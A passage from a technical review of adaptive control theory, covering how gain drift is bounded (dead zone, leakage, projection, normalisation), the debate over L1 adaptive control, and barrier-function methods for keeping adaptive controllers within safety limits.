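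A persistent disturbance keeps the output from settling at zero, so these controllers stop adapting inside a band around zero. Outside a band of half-width λ, the gain rises at the rate k' = |y|(|y| − λ). Berger and colleagues prove that the gain then converges. Outside the band, a disturbance of size at most D has no more effect than an increase of D/λ in the growth rate of the plant in the running example, and a finite gain can overcome that. With D = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the gain in that example stays below 6.2 by their inequality.

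Funnel control, a later member of the family, recomputes the gain from the current error instead of accumulating the gain over time. The designer draws a boundary around the desired output, often one that narrows with time, and the controller sets the gain according to the distance between the error and this boundary. The gain rises as the error approaches the boundary and falls as the error moves away. The stability proof shows that the error always keeps some distance from the boundary, so the gain stays bounded.

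These guarantees depend on assumptions that rule out the danger. *A low-complexity funnel control approach for non-linear systems of higher-order* (2025) lists the structural conditions. The plant's internal dynamics must be stable, since high gain can otherwise force the output to zero while hidden states grow. The control direction must not change. The designer must know the relative degree, the assumption that Rohrs and his co-authors attacked in the 1980s. The paper also describes relative degrees above one as a persistent challenge for high-gain adaptive control. Berger and colleagues add that the theory implicitly assumes actuators without limits.

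The two-lag plant shows how adaptation can fail when a designer gets the relative degree wrong. With d = 0.1 and a band of λ = 0.005, the offset d/(k − 1) lies outside the band until k reaches 21. The law for relative degree one therefore keeps raising the gain, and the loop becomes unstable at k = 16.2. The theorem guarantees a bounded gain for the modelled plant, but the real loop is unstable at the gain that the chosen accuracy requires.

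### Instability must show in the measured cost

A process can fail even with constant parameters if the measured quantity that drives adaptation does not reveal instability. Morse gives a case that fits the running plant, x' = x + u. The controller estimates the coefficients of x and u and adjusts a feedback gain to suit the estimates. Suppose the estimates are 1 and 0 and the gain is 0. The controller's internal model is then x' = x, in which the command u has no effect. Because the gain is 0, the real plant receives no command, and x grows exponentially, as the model predicts. The prediction error is therefore zero, and no parameter changes.

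Morse proves that a tuner cannot guarantee stability if its parameters can settle at values where the error signal stays at zero while the state grows without limit. If the designer knows the direction in which the control acts, a different law avoids this by letting the parameters settle only where the model predicts a stable loop.

Stefanovic, Paul and Safonov (2005), in *Safe Adaptive Switching Through Infinite Controller Set*, turn this into a requirement on the cost, the number an adaptive algorithm uses to rank candidate controllers. They call a cost detectable if it goes to infinity whenever the recorded data show that the controller in the loop is not stabilising the plant. The resulting approach, which they call safe adaptive control, is meant to stabilise the plant whenever at least one candidate controller can, without further assumptions about the plant.

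The method has to score controllers that are not in use. For each candidate K, the algorithm computes a fictitious reference r̃, the command that would have produced the recorded input u and output y if K had been in the loop throughout. For a plain gain with u = K(r − y), this is r̃ = y + u/K. A suitable cost is the largest value so far of

(‖u‖² + ‖y‖²) / (‖r̃‖² + α),

where ‖·‖² is the integral of the squared signal up to that time and α is a small positive constant. The algorithm changes controllers only when the current one's cost exceeds the lowest cost by a fixed margin ε.

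The proof relies on dividing by r̃. If K stabilises the plant, u and y can be large only if r̃ is also large, so the cost of K is bounded. Costs never fall, so the lowest cost can only rise, and it stays within that bound. Each switch requires a margin of ε, so a finite list of candidates allows only finitely many switches. The last controller has a finite cost, so by cost detectability its loop is stable.

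If the candidates form a continuous range, Stefanovic and colleagues also require the cost to go to infinity as a controller's parameters do. In their example, they add the penalty γ‖θ‖² to the cost, where θ is the parameter vector. This keeps the parameters of any selected controller bounded, so their algorithm treats unbounded adaptation as failure by construction.

They show the danger of a bad cost function in a simulation with three candidate controllers, only one of which stabilised the plant. The cost was the current squared error plus a sum of past squared errors that faded with time, and it was not divided by r̃. The simulation began with the stabilising controller in the loop, but once switching was allowed after five seconds, the algorithm discarded it and stayed with a destabilising one. Without the division, growing signals can raise the cost of every candidate, including the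 stabilising one.

Wang, Paul and colleagues, in *Cost-detectability and Stability of Adaptive Control Systems*, found that each candidate must also allow a stable computation of r̃. Otherwise r̃ can grow as fast as the unstable signals, which keeps the ratio finite. Cheong, in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control With Weak Cost-detectability*, showed that the definition can be relaxed so that a finite final cost must still imply stability, but a stable loop need not have a finite cost.

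*Safe Adaptive Switching Control* (Stefanovic and Safonov, 2008) claims that the method removes the risk of instability from a wrong plant model. This is true of the eventual outcome, but the method can do a lot of damage before then. *Unfalsified Adaptive Control* (Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon, 2007) tests it on the running example's plant with two candidate gains, 2 and 0.5. The loop started with the gain of 2, the only one that stabilises the plant. The reference was a sine wave, and the algorithm could switch every five seconds.

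From x(0) = 0, the algorithm replaced the good gain with the bad one after five seconds and switched back five seconds later. From x(0) = 10, the bad gain stayed in the loop for 20 seconds and the command reached about 7,500. From x(0) = 120, it stayed for 35 seconds and the command reached 1.2 million. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that no single limit on how long the bad gain stays in the loop holds for all starting conditions. They also prove that the cost function for a destabilising controller can stay finite while that controller is not connected, so the algorithm may have to connect it to detect the instability.

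Jin, Chang and Safonov later designed a cost function that gradually discounts old data. In their analysis and simulations, it detected instability sooner when the plant changed slowly or rarely, and it reduced the effect that Dehghani and his co-authors had found. Some of that effect may be unavoidable. Dehghani and his co-authors suggest that perhaps no algorithm can avoid it without prior knowledge of the plant, but they point out that designers usually have some knowledge they could use.

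## How can a bound be built into the adaptation law?

Under the law k' = x², a disturbance that never ends keeps raising the gain, so bounding the gain requires changing the law. Engineers can stop adaptation when the error is small, let the parameters decay, confine them to a fixed range, or slow the updates when signals are large. According to *Regression Filtration with Resetting to Provide Exponential Convergence of MRAC* (2021), practitioners always add such a modification to the conventional law.

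Each change repairs the same proof, in which a disturbance d lets V = x²/2 + (k − 2)²/2 rise inside a narrow strip, however large k is. With a comparison gain k* above 1 in place of the 2,

V' = −(k* − 1)x² + dx,

and the strip ends at x = d/(k* − 1). To bound k, the designer can either hold it still inside the strip or make V fall there once k is large.

### Dead zone

A dead zone switches adaptation off while the error is small:

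k' = x² if |x| > ε, and k' = 0 otherwise.

Lavretsky justifies the dead zone by observing that small errors consist mostly of noise and disturbance. In his simulation of the plant x' = x + 3u with a noisy measurement and a constant command, the gains drift under the original law and stop drifting once he adds the dead zone.

For the proof, let D be the largest possible disturbance and choose k* = 1 + D/ε, which makes the strip exactly as wide as the dead zone. V cannot rise outside the dead zone. Inside it, k is constant and x enters and leaves at distance ε from zero, so V has the same value on leaving as on entering. V therefore never exceeds its initial value while adaptation is on.

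With ε = 0.02 and d = 0.1, k* is 6 and V starts at 18.5, so k must stay below 12.1. It actually stops at 6, when the offset 0.1/(k − 1) has shrunk to 0.02. This takes a little over an hour if time is in seconds. If the disturbance then ends, k stays at 6 and x decays to zero.

The weakness is that D has to be known. If the disturbance is 0.4, the offset does not fit inside the dead zone until k reaches 21. On the plant with two actuator lags, the loop becomes unstable when the gain reaches 16.2, which happens after about two hours. A test with d = 0.1 would not have revealed this. To be safe against a disturbance of 0.4, the designer would have to set ε above 0.026 and accept errors of that size.

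This difficulty is worse for controllers that use a neural network to represent unknown plant behaviour. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) notes that the threshold then depends on bounds for the network's approximation error and for the strength of the control input, and that the designer may know neither. The threshold also reduces accuracy when a controller follows a changing command, because adaptation stops as soon as the error is below ε, even if better gains would remove the rest of it.

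### Leakage

Leakage makes the parameter decay unless the error keeps pushing it up:

k' = x² − σk, with σ a small positive number.

Ioannou and Kokotovic introduced it, and engineers also call it sigma-modification, after the symbol. It adds the term −σ(k − 2)k to V', which is strongly negative when k is large. Completing the squares gives

V' ≤ −σV + d²/2 + 2σ,

so V eventually falls to 2 + d²/(2σ) or below. For σ = 0.001 and d = 0.1 this limit is 7, and k cannot stay above 5.7. The designer does not need to know D to be sure that some bound exists, which is the main advantage over a dead zone.

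The gain settles where the leakage balances the error, at k(k − 1)² = d²/σ. For a disturbance of d = 0.1, the gain settles at 2.9, with an offset of 0.054. For d = 0.4 it settles at only 6.1, and d would have to be 1.9 for the gain to reach 16.2.

When the disturbance ends, this law produces the bursts that Sane and his co-authors described. The gain falls to 1 after about 1,050 seconds and keeps falling while x grows from its tiny remaining value. If a disturbance of one millionth remains, x reaches about 0.12 before the gain recovers. If no disturbance remains, the gain falls to 0.2 and x reaches 0.8.

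In this example the bursts shrink into oscillations with a period of 140 seconds, whose amplitude takes about 2,000 seconds to fall by 63%. The loop eventually settles at k = 1 and x = √σ, or 0.032, whereas the original law would have brought x to zero. A smaller σ reduces this final error but lets the gain rise further while a disturbance lasts. With σ = 0.0001, the final error is 0.01 and the gain rises to 5.3.

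The constant 2σ in the inequality is σk*²/2 with k* = 2, so the bound depends on a gain the designer is assumed not to know. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) lists this dependence and poor transients as weaknesses of leakage. In its example, the unknown parameter is 3, the initial estimate is 0 and there is no disturbance. Its formula for the region where state and parameter error must end up gives a radius of 3, so the theorem allows the final estimate to be as wrong as the first. Even so, a designer may have little choice but to use leakage. In a comparison with four adaptive parameters, *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) found that the controller without leakage regulated the output very well under a persistent disturbance, but its parameters grew without bound.

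Leakage has two common refinements. If the designer already has a reasonable gain k₀, the leakage can pull the gain towards k₀ instead of zero, using k' = x² − σ(k − k₀). With k₀ = 2, the gain in the running example returns to 2 when the disturbance ends, and x goes to zero. The other refinement applies leakage only when the parameters exceed a known limit, so below that limit the original law keeps its exact convergence. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2011) includes this version in its review of robust laws.

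### Error-weighted leakage

Leakage does its damage while the error is near zero. Error-weighted leakage, or e-modification, therefore makes the decay proportional to the size of the error:

k' = x² − σ|x|k.

Now V' is at most −|x|·(|x| + σ(k − 1)² − σ − |d|). V can rise only where the bracketed term is negative, which is a bounded region. For σ = 0.02 and d = 0.1, this region lies within |x| < 0.12 and k < 3.45. The level sets of V that enclose it extend to larger k, so the proof bounds k by 5.5 from the usual initial conditions.

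The gain settles where k(k − 1) = |d|/σ, which here is 2.8. When the disturbance ends cleanly, x decays within a few seconds and the leakage stops with it, so k hardly changes instead of collapsing.

Real disturbances rarely stop completely. If a disturbance of 0.001 remains, the error is small but not zero, and the leakage term exceeds x². Over roughly ten hours the gain falls to 1.05, leaving an error of 0.021, about twenty times the disturbance. As with ordinary leakage, the designer can prove that a bound exists without knowing D, but needs D and some idea of k* to calculate it. Lavretsky describes both kinds of leakage as damping added to the adaptation law, and notes that more damping slows adaptation.

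### Projection onto a known set

Projection keeps the original law but prevents the parameters from leaving a set that the designer has fixed. With one gain and an upper limit of 10, k' = x² until k reaches 10, and then k stays there. An abrupt stop makes the law discontinuous, so most designs use a boundary layer. Suppose the layer runs from 9 to 10. Inside it the update becomes

k' = x²(1 − f), where f = (k² − 81)/19.

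The factor 1 − f falls from one at the inner edge to zero at the outer edge. With several parameters, the set must be convex, and projection weakens only the part of the update that points out of the set, leaving movement along the boundary or back inside unchanged.

The proof takes the steps in a different order. Leakage and dead zones bound the error and the parameters together. With projection, k stays below 10 by construction, whatever x does. The change to the law then adds a term to V' that is never positive, provided that k* lies inside the set, because blocking an outward movement cannot take k further from k*. In the running example this leaves

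V' ≤ −V + 32 + d²/2,

where 32 is the largest value of (k − 2)²/2 for a gain between 0 and 10. The resulting bound on x is about 8, while the offset that actually remains for d = 0.1 is 0.011. The proof guarantees that x is bounded but gives a poor estimate of its size.

Because the parameter bound does not depend on the error, projection also works against disturbances that grow with the state, as unmodelled dynamics do. Matsutani and colleagues use this to prove boundedness from any initial plant state, whereas earlier results covered only initial states within some region. Their proof requires the limit on the feedback gains, times the strength of the plant's input and of the neglected dynamics, to be smaller than the product of the decay rates of the reference model and the neglected dynamics. A tighter limit on the gains therefore allows slower actuators. Their result for time delays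 is weak because, as they concede, its sufficient condition essentially requires the plant to be stable without control, which excludes the running example.

The bound works only if the limit is chosen correctly. In the running example, 10 works because it lies between 1, the gain needed to stabilise the plant, and 16.2, where the lagged loop becomes unstable. For a plant x' = 12x + u, the same limit would hold k too low to stabilise the plant, and x would grow exponentially.

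*Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) reported experiments in which projection stopped the drift, but found no well-defined procedure for choosing the limit. One suggestion is to run several experiments without projection and see how far the parameters move. This exposes the machine to the drift that projection is meant to prevent, and the result applies only to the conditions tested.

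The next table compares three of the methods on the running example. It lists the gains that the laws lead to if actuator lags are ignored.

| | d = 0.1 | d = 0.4 | After the disturbance ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone, ε = 0.02 | k = 6, x = 0.02 | k = 21, x = 0.02 | k stays, x goes to 0 |
| Leakage, σ = 0.001 | k = 2.9, x = 0.054 | k = 6.1, x = 0.078 | k sinks to 1, x settles at 0.032 after bursts |
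| Projection at 10 | k = 10, x = 0.011 | k = 10, x = 0.044 | k stays, x goes to 0 |

If the designer trusts the limit of 10, projection is the best of the three, since it bounds the gain under any disturbance and loses no accuracy. But a long disturbance always drives the gain to the limit, where the loop has the least margin against lags. Adding a dead zone helps. With d = 0.1 the gain then stops at 6, and with d = 0.4 projection stops it at 10. *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) shows that a dead zone and parameter limits fit directly into its controller for nonlinear plants, and a rocket controller discussed later combines gain limits with leakage.

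### Normalisation

Normalisation addresses a different route to high gain. Under k' = x², one large error can raise the gain too far within seconds. From x(0) = 100, for example, the undisturbed running example ends with a gain of 101. Dividing the update by a measure of signal size limits its speed:

k' = x²/(1 + x²).

The gain now ends at 4.2 from the same start. But it adapts more slowly when the error is large, so x peaks at 165, compared with barely above 100 under the original law.

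To prove boundedness for this law, the designer replaces x²/2 in V with ½ln(1 + x²). The terms in k cancel as before, leaving

V' = (−x² + dx)/(1 + x²).

Normalisation still leaves a strip in which V can rise. For small x the denominator is nearly 1, so the gain drifts according to the same cube-root law. Normalisation therefore has to be combined with a dead zone, leakage or projection.

Normalization is mainly used for unmodelled dynamics when only the plant's output is available. The disturbance they cause grows with the signals in the loop, so no constant D bounds it, and the arguments for a dead zone or leakage do not apply directly. The designer divides the error and the signals in the adaptation law by a quantity m that grows at least as fast as the disturbance. The disturbance divided by m is bounded, so the law behaves as if the disturbance itself were bounded. Constructing m, usually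 by filtering the plant's input and output, requires knowing a minimum rate at which the unmodelled dynamics decay.

Researchers disputed how much protection this gives. In 1989, Khargonekar and Ortega wrote that the proofs in four earlier papers did not establish a non-vanishing robustness margin, meaning a fixed amount of unmodelled dynamics that the controller is guaranteed to tolerate. A co-author of two of those papers defended the proofs in *Reply to 'Comments on the robust stability analysis of adaptive controllers'* (1990). Even a margin that is certainly above zero helps an engineer only if someone can calculate it for the specific machine.

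### L1 adaptive control

A bounded parameter can still produce a violent command if it changes quickly. Designers want fast adaptation because it keeps the plant close to the reference model, but in a standard adaptive controller it also makes the loop less tolerant of lag. Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011) show this in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* for the plant x' = −x + u + s, where the controller estimates an unknown input s at adaptation rate Γ. Their formula gives a phase margin (the extra lag the loop can take before it becomes unstable) of 5.7 degrees for Γ = 100 and 0.6 degrees for Γ = 10,000. They argue that leakage stops parameter drift but doesn't address this problem, because nothing in the standard design limits the frequencies at which the controller acts.

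L1 adaptive control is their answer. It lets the estimate change quickly but puts a low-pass filter between the estimate and the actuator. To apply it to the running example, write the plant as

x' = −x + u + θx,

where θ is 2 but unknown to the designer, and x' = −x is the desired behaviour. The controller has three parts.

- A predictor simulates the plant with the current estimate k in place of θ: x̂' = −x̂ + u + kx.
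- The adaptation law uses the prediction error x̃ = x̂ − x in place of the tracking error: k' = −Γx·x̃, with projection to keep k within known limits.
- The command follows −kx through a filter of bandwidth ω: u' = −ω(u + kx). It responds to changes in kx slower than ω and smooths out faster ones.

The Lyapunov function V = x̃²/2 + (k − 2)²/(2Γ) has V' ≤ −x̃² for any command, so if the predictor starts at the plant's actual state and k starts at 0, |x̃| never exceeds 2/√Γ, or 0.02 for Γ = 10,000. This bound alone does not show that the plant is stable, because x and x̂ could diverge together.

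For that, the theory imposes a condition on the filter. The L1 norm of a stable linear system is the largest factor by which it can magnify the peak of an input. The designer takes the system that turns the unfiltered remainder of θx into motion of the plant, and requires its L1 norm times the largest possible |θ| to be below one. In the running example, this means ω > 2 if the known bound on |θ| is 2, and ω > 7.3 if the bound is 5.

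The claimed bounds compare the real loop with an ideal one that has the same filtered controller but uses the true θ in place of its estimate. When the condition holds, the state and the command of the two loops differ by at most a constant divided by √Γ, from the start of the run. Adapting a hundred times faster therefore makes both bounds ten times smaller. In Cao and Hovakimyan, *Design and Analysis of a Novel L1 Adaptive Control Architecture*, the bound on the command is the main novelty, since earlier work on transients had bounded only the tracking error. For the simple plant above, the phase margin also stays away from zero as Γ grows, and the gain margin tends to a factor of two.

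L1 control gets its parameter bound from projection, and the filter adds a bound on the command. There is still a trade-off between performance and robustness. A higher ω brings the ideal loop closer to the desired behaviour, but Hovakimyan and colleagues acknowledge that it also leads to high-gain control with less tolerance of delay. The group's *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control* describes the best choice of filter as the theory's open question.

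### The dispute over L1 adaptive control

Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*, argue that the filter makes the adaptation pointless. The running example shows why in a few lines. Write the estimate as k = 2 + k̃, where k̃ is its error. The filtered command then obeys

u' = −ωu − 2ωx − ωk̃x.

According to the plant equation, 2x = x' + x − u. When we substitute this for 2x, the terms in u cancel:

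u' = −ω(x' + x) − ωk̃x.

Without the last term, this is a proportional-integral (PI) controller, which adds a multiple of x to a multiple of its integral over time. Here both multipliers are ω, and the unknown θ no longer appears. Ortega and Panteley prove the same result for linear plants of any order, if the controller measures the whole state, the parameters are constant and the designer knows how the input acts. They also prove that the last term tends to zero whenever the loop stays bounded, and that L1 control does not keep the loop bounded whenever the PI controller does not stabilise the plant.

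They make two further objections to the claimed bounds. First, the bound on the prediction error holds only if the predictor starts at exactly the plant's state, a requirement they consider fragile. Second, the L1 condition is far stricter than the PI controller needs for stability. In the running example, the PI loop is stable for every ω above 1, but the L1 condition requires ω above 2 even when θ is known perfectly.

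Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues (2014), in *L1-Adaptive Control*, compared L1 adaptive control with a standard adaptive controller on a simple plant with a measured state. In their analysis, the filter made the bounds on performance and stability margin worse. They also found that very high adaptation rates reduce robustness to unmodelled dynamics and make the adaptation law stiff, meaning that a computer needs extremely short time steps to solve it without numerical instability. *What is L1 adaptive control* adds that earlier adaptive control schemes had already used filters without losing exact tracking.

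Hovakimyan's group rejected the critics' theoretical claims and published rebuttals. The *Q&A* accepts that, for a linear plant with known parameters and an unknown disturbance, L1 control is a PI controller modified to integrate the prediction error and filter the command. It argues that the integrator gain in an ordinary PI controller sets both performance and robustness, but that with the filter, designers can raise the gain as far as the processor permits and so compensate for uncertainties that change quickly. *Voltage Control of DC Islanded Microgrids* (2018) also defends the method, arguing that one critique rests on a misreading of where the filter enters the loop. It grants that high adaptation rates can make the equations stiff, but maintains that engineers can remedy this.

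For linear plants with constant parameters, the critics have the better case. The cancellation is exact for any adaptation rate, and Ortega and Panteley quote a 2011 abstract in which the L1 group itself writes that the controllers "approximate an implementable non-adaptive linear controller". For the running example, a PI controller with ω = 3 gives x'' + 2x' + 3x = 0, which is stable and contains no parameter that could drift. The proof does not cover nonlinear plants or rapidly changing parameters, for which the L1 group claims the main benefit.

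A team including Gregory and Rohrs's co-author Valavani based a flight test of a small unmanned aircraft on the Rohrs counterexample and reported that L1 control stayed stable and predictable. Ortega and Panteley would expect this, since a PI controller is robust too, so successful flights alone do not decide the question. Deciding it would require flying the equivalent PI controller on the same aircraft under the same conditions.

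| Method | Law in the running example | What the designer must know | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | k' = x² only if \|x\| > ε | Largest disturbance | Errors up to ε remain; gain too high if the disturbance is larger than assumed |
| Leakage | k' = x² − σk | Nothing for some bound to exist; disturbance and k* to calculate it | Gain decays in quiet periods, with bursts and a lasting error |
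| Error-weighted leakage | k' = x² − σ\|x\|k | As for leakage | Gain decays under small persistent disturbances |
| Projection | k' = x² until k reaches its limit | A limit between the needed and the destabilising gain | No stability if the limit is wrong; long disturbances drive the gain to the limit |
| Normalisation | k' = x²/(1 + x²) | Minimum decay rate of the unmodelled dynamics | Slow response to large errors; does not stop drift alone |
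| L1 adaptive control | k' = −Γx·x̃ with projection; u' = −ω(u + kx) | Limits on θ and a suitable filter bandwidth | Fast computation; close to a fixed PI controller on linear plants |

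## Does bounded adaptation keep the process inside its safety limits?

A bound on the state protects a machine only if it is below the machine's safety limit, and the boundedness proofs don't ensure that it is. With projection at 10, the running example has a proven bound on x of about 8. If x is the pressure deviation in a vessel that bursts at a deviation of 1.2, x could stay within the proven bound and still burst the vessel.

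Engineers who work on safety therefore ask for forward invariance instead. The designer declares a set of states safe, and the set is forward invariant if a plant that starts inside it never leaves. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (Taylor and Ames, 2019) points out that the stability guarantees of adaptive control do not ensure this, because they apply to the state and the parameter error jointly. The state may grow large before it settles, as long as the parameter error shrinks meanwhile.

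### How fast the controller has to adapt

In the undisturbed running example, x peaks at √(1 + 1/g) and the gain ends at 1 + √(1 + g), so faster adaptation lowers the peak but raises the final gain. The designer therefore needs g above 2.3 to keep x within a limit of 1.2, and below about 230 to keep the final gain under 16.2, where the loop with two actuator lags becomes unstable.

That range is too wide, because both formulas leave out the lags while the gain is rising. In the first tenth of a second the lagged command has hardly any effect, and x grows regardless. When the lags are included, x stays below 1.2 only if g is nearly 10 or more. At the other end, g = 100 is already far too high, because the gain passes 16.2 after about 0.15 seconds, while x is still above 1, and the loop cannot recover.

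Whether a run stays within the limit depends on its starting point as well as the adaptation rate. Even without lags, a run that starts at x = 1.19 needs g to be at least 42 to stay below 1.2. From x = 1.199 it needs 417, and the gain would then end at 25.5, where the lagged loop is unstable. So for a start close enough to the limit, no constant adaptation rate is fast enough to keep x below the limit and slow enough to keep the lagged loop stable. Better prior knowledge helps a lot, because starting k at 0.5 instead of 0 halves the initial error and cuts the required rate to a quarter.

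### Barrier functions

A barrier function h is non-negative exactly where the plant is safe. For the limit of 1.2 a convenient choice is

h = (1.44 − x²)/2.

The plant stays safe if h always satisfies

h' ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. On the boundary h is zero, so the condition forbids any further decrease. Inside the safe set h may fall, but no faster than an exponential decay, which never reaches zero.

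For a plant x' = f(x) + b(x)u, the rate of change of h depends on the command u, so the condition limits which commands are allowed. The function h is a control barrier function if every safe state has at least one command that meets the condition. Engineers usually enforce the condition with a safety filter, which replaces the requested command with the nearest one that meets it. Because the condition is linear in u, the filter only has to solve a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program, at each step.

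For the running plant x' = x + u, the condition with α = 1 and x positive becomes

u ≤ −x + (1.44 − x²)/(2x).

At x = 0.5 any command up to 0.69 is allowed. At x = 1 the command must be −0.78 or lower, and at the limit it must be −1.2 or lower to cancel the plant's own growth. The adaptive controller starts with k = 0, so its initial command is zero and a filter would override it immediately.

This filter, however, uses the plant's coefficient, which the adaptive designer doesn't know. Suppose the true plant is x' = 1.5x + u and the filter still uses a coefficient of 1. If the requested command is zero, the filtered loop obeys x' = 0.72/x, so x passes 1.2 after 0.31 seconds and keeps growing, even though the condition is met at every instant when calculated with the filter's coefficient.

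### Adaptive barrier functions

Taylor and Ames combined the two methods by letting the controller adjust its parameter estimate in the direction that protects h. The running example turns out to be a case of this. Write the plant as x' = θx + u, with θ = 1 unknown, and treat k as an estimate of θ, so that u = −kx cancels the growth if k is right. Then

h' = (k − θ)x².

The squared parameter error (k − θ)²/(2g) changes at the same rate as h because k' = gx², so the difference between them is constant. If h is at least as large as this error term at the start, h can never become negative. With h(x(0)) = 0.22 and an initial error of 1, this requires g ≥ 1/(2 × 0.22), which is the 2.3 found above.

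*Unmatched Control Barrier Functions* (Lopez and Slotine, 2022) gives the same rule for a much wider class of plants. The adaptation rate must be at least the square of the largest possible parameter error, divided by twice the initial value of h.

The method of Taylor and Ames requires that h, calculated with the estimated parameters, never decrease, so the plant is not allowed to move closer to the limit even when it is far away. Lopez, Slotine and How (2020), in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, describe this as operating in a set that keeps shrinking. Taylor and Ames also proposed a version that adapts only near the boundary, but Lopez and colleagues show with a one-variable plant that it can chatter. In their example, the command is zero outside a band next to the limit and equal to the parameter estimate inside it. Once the estimate is large enough to push the plant out of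 the band, the command switches off, the plant drifts back in, and the cycle repeats at high frequency.

Lopez and colleagues let the plant approach a tightened limit instead. The plant must keep

h ≥ (largest possible parameter error)²/(2g).

In the running example with g = 10, a possible error of 1 tightens the limit on x from 1.2 to 1.16, and a possible error of 2 tightens it to 1.02. Faster adaptation would restore the lost range, but the paper advises against relying on it because high adaptation rates have known ill effects. Its preferred remedy is to reduce the possible error by discarding every parameter value that the recorded data contradict, which can only enlarge the safe region. This method assumes a limit D on how far noise and disturbances can distort the data. If D is too small, the method may discard the true value.

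Another method makes boundedness imply safety. The designer adds an artificial state, such as 1/h, that goes to infinity at the safety limit, then designs a controller that keeps all states bounded. *Safe Adaptive Feedback Control via Barrier States* (Satharasi, Ogri and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to unknown parameters. Its estimator needs a known bound on the parameters, and signals that vary enough over some finite interval to determine every parameter.

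### A safety filter on the reference model

In a model-reference controller, the filter can instead act on the command that enters the reference model. The designer knows this model exactly, so a barrier condition on it does not depend on any unknown parameters. Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2023) take this approach in *Safe and Stable Adaptive Control for a Class of Dynamic Systems*. They keep the model safe with a constant buffer Δ and use an ordinary adaptation law to make the plant follow the model.

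The difficulty is the period before the plant follows well. They show that the plant's barrier function satisfies

h' ≥ −γh + Δ − F,

where γ plays the part of α, and F grows with the tracking error and with the difference between the actual command and the ideal one. F goes to zero as the controller adapts, so after some finite time the buffer covers it. Until then, the theorem requires the plant to stay far enough from the limit that γh exceeds the largest value of F.

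That requirement comes close to assuming the conclusion. The length of the learning period and the size of F depend on the unknown parameters, so a designer can't check the condition in advance. The theorem is still useful, but it shows only that a plant stays safe if the learning period ends before the plant approaches its limit.

To make the condition easier to meet, Autenrieb and Annaswamy reduce γ when the plant's distance from the limit differs from the model's. The model then approaches the limit more slowly while tracking is poor. They tested this on two simulated plants.

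- In an obstacle-avoidance task with several starting points, most of the trajectories shown entered an obstacle when γ was constant, although the controller was learning the parameters. With the variable γ, none did.
- In a missile simulation, the fin had 60% of its assumed effect and the airframe's coefficients were 20% too large. The command asked for an angle of attack of 5 degrees and the limit was 4. With constant γ the missile exceeded the limit. With variable γ it approached 4 degrees as the model's errors shrank.

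Both versions adapt and differ only in the error-dependent term, so the comparison is a fair test of that term. But it covers only a few runs, and the theorem does not prove that the variable γ is always enough.

### A buffer that depends on the tracking error

Two years later, *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy, 2025) removed the assumption about the learning period. Its method keeps the reference model further from the limit than the plant can deviate from the model.

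The proof is short when the command acts directly on h'. Let h_m be the barrier function evaluated at the model's state, e the tracking error and κ the steepest slope of h. The plant's h differs from h_m by at most κ|e|, so the plant is safe whenever h_m ≥ κ|e|. Consider

H = h_m² − κ²e².

The filter keeps the rate of change of h_m at or above −αh_m + Δ, with Δ chosen to outweigh any growth in e. This gives H' ≥ −2αH, so H stays non-negative if it starts non-negative.

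For a single state with an uncertain term θx and a reference model that decays at rate a, the buffer is

Δ = κ²·[(α − a)e² + Ψ|x·e|]/h_m,

or zero if that is negative. Ψ is the largest parameter error still possible within the known range. The buffer increases with the tracking error and also when the model is close to the limit, where a small error matters more. As the tracking error goes to zero the buffer disappears, whether or not the controller has found the true parameters. Only a constant buffer remains, and the designer can make it as small as desired.

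The theorem still requires the model to begin further from the limit than the initial tracking error could account for, and the true parameters to lie in a known, bounded, convex set. A second design in the same paper covers the case where actuator strength is also unknown. Far from the limit, it assumes the plant already behaves like the reference model. Close to the limit, it assumes the worst parameters in the known range, and in between it blends the two.

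Fisher and colleagues compared both designs with the two earlier adaptive barrier methods on a simulated mass held by a spring and damper. The desired path ended inside a round pillar, so every controller had to deviate from it. All four kept the mass out of the pillar. The earlier methods stopped the mass at a distance that depended on how wide the assumed parameter ranges were, while the new ones let it come much closer. The blended design produced a jittering command after about 12 seconds, because the simulated computer updated the command only 100 times a second and the blend could switch from one extreme to the other within one update. Discarding parameter values that contradict the data reduced the jitter and greatly improved the method of Lopez and colleagues.

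The simulated plant did not meet all the theorem's conditions, because one of the sets that the proof requires to be bounded was unbounded. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a modified barrier function that would fix the problem.

### A margin computed from the parameter error

*Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (Dorsey, Garg and Goel, 2026) sets a stronger requirement than invariance. The plant may start outside the safe set, perhaps after an external shock, and must enter it within a known time, stay there and converge to a goal.

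Their filter uses the estimated parameters and adds a margin to the barrier condition. The margin is β, an upper bound on the parameter error, multiplied by how strongly the parameters affect h'. For the example plant, this is βx². With an estimate of 1 and β = 0.5, the command at the limit must be −1.8 instead of −1.2. This is just enough for the plant with coefficient 1.5, on which the earlier filter failed.

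The controller computes β as it runs. It compares measured behaviour with what the estimate predicts, and for their adaptation law the squared parameter error falls at exactly 2Γ times the squared prediction error ε², where Γ is the adaptation rate. Starting from a known initial bound β₀,

β² = β₀² − 2Γ·∫ε² dt.

This never increases and needs no persistent excitation. If the signals have varied enough over some interval to determine every parameter, a second calculation gives the error exactly.

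Dorsey and colleagues compared three controllers in simulations of an unstable plant with two states, a safe disc of radius 1.5 and one unknown parameter. The parameter's true value was 2, and the first estimate was 0.

| Controller | Start outside the disc | Start inside the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true parameter, no margin | Enters after 0.64 s and stays | Stays inside |
| Estimate fixed at 0, no margin | Enters after 0.71 s, then leaves | Leaves after 4.54 s |
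| Adapts, with margin | Enters after 0.53 s and stays | Stays inside |

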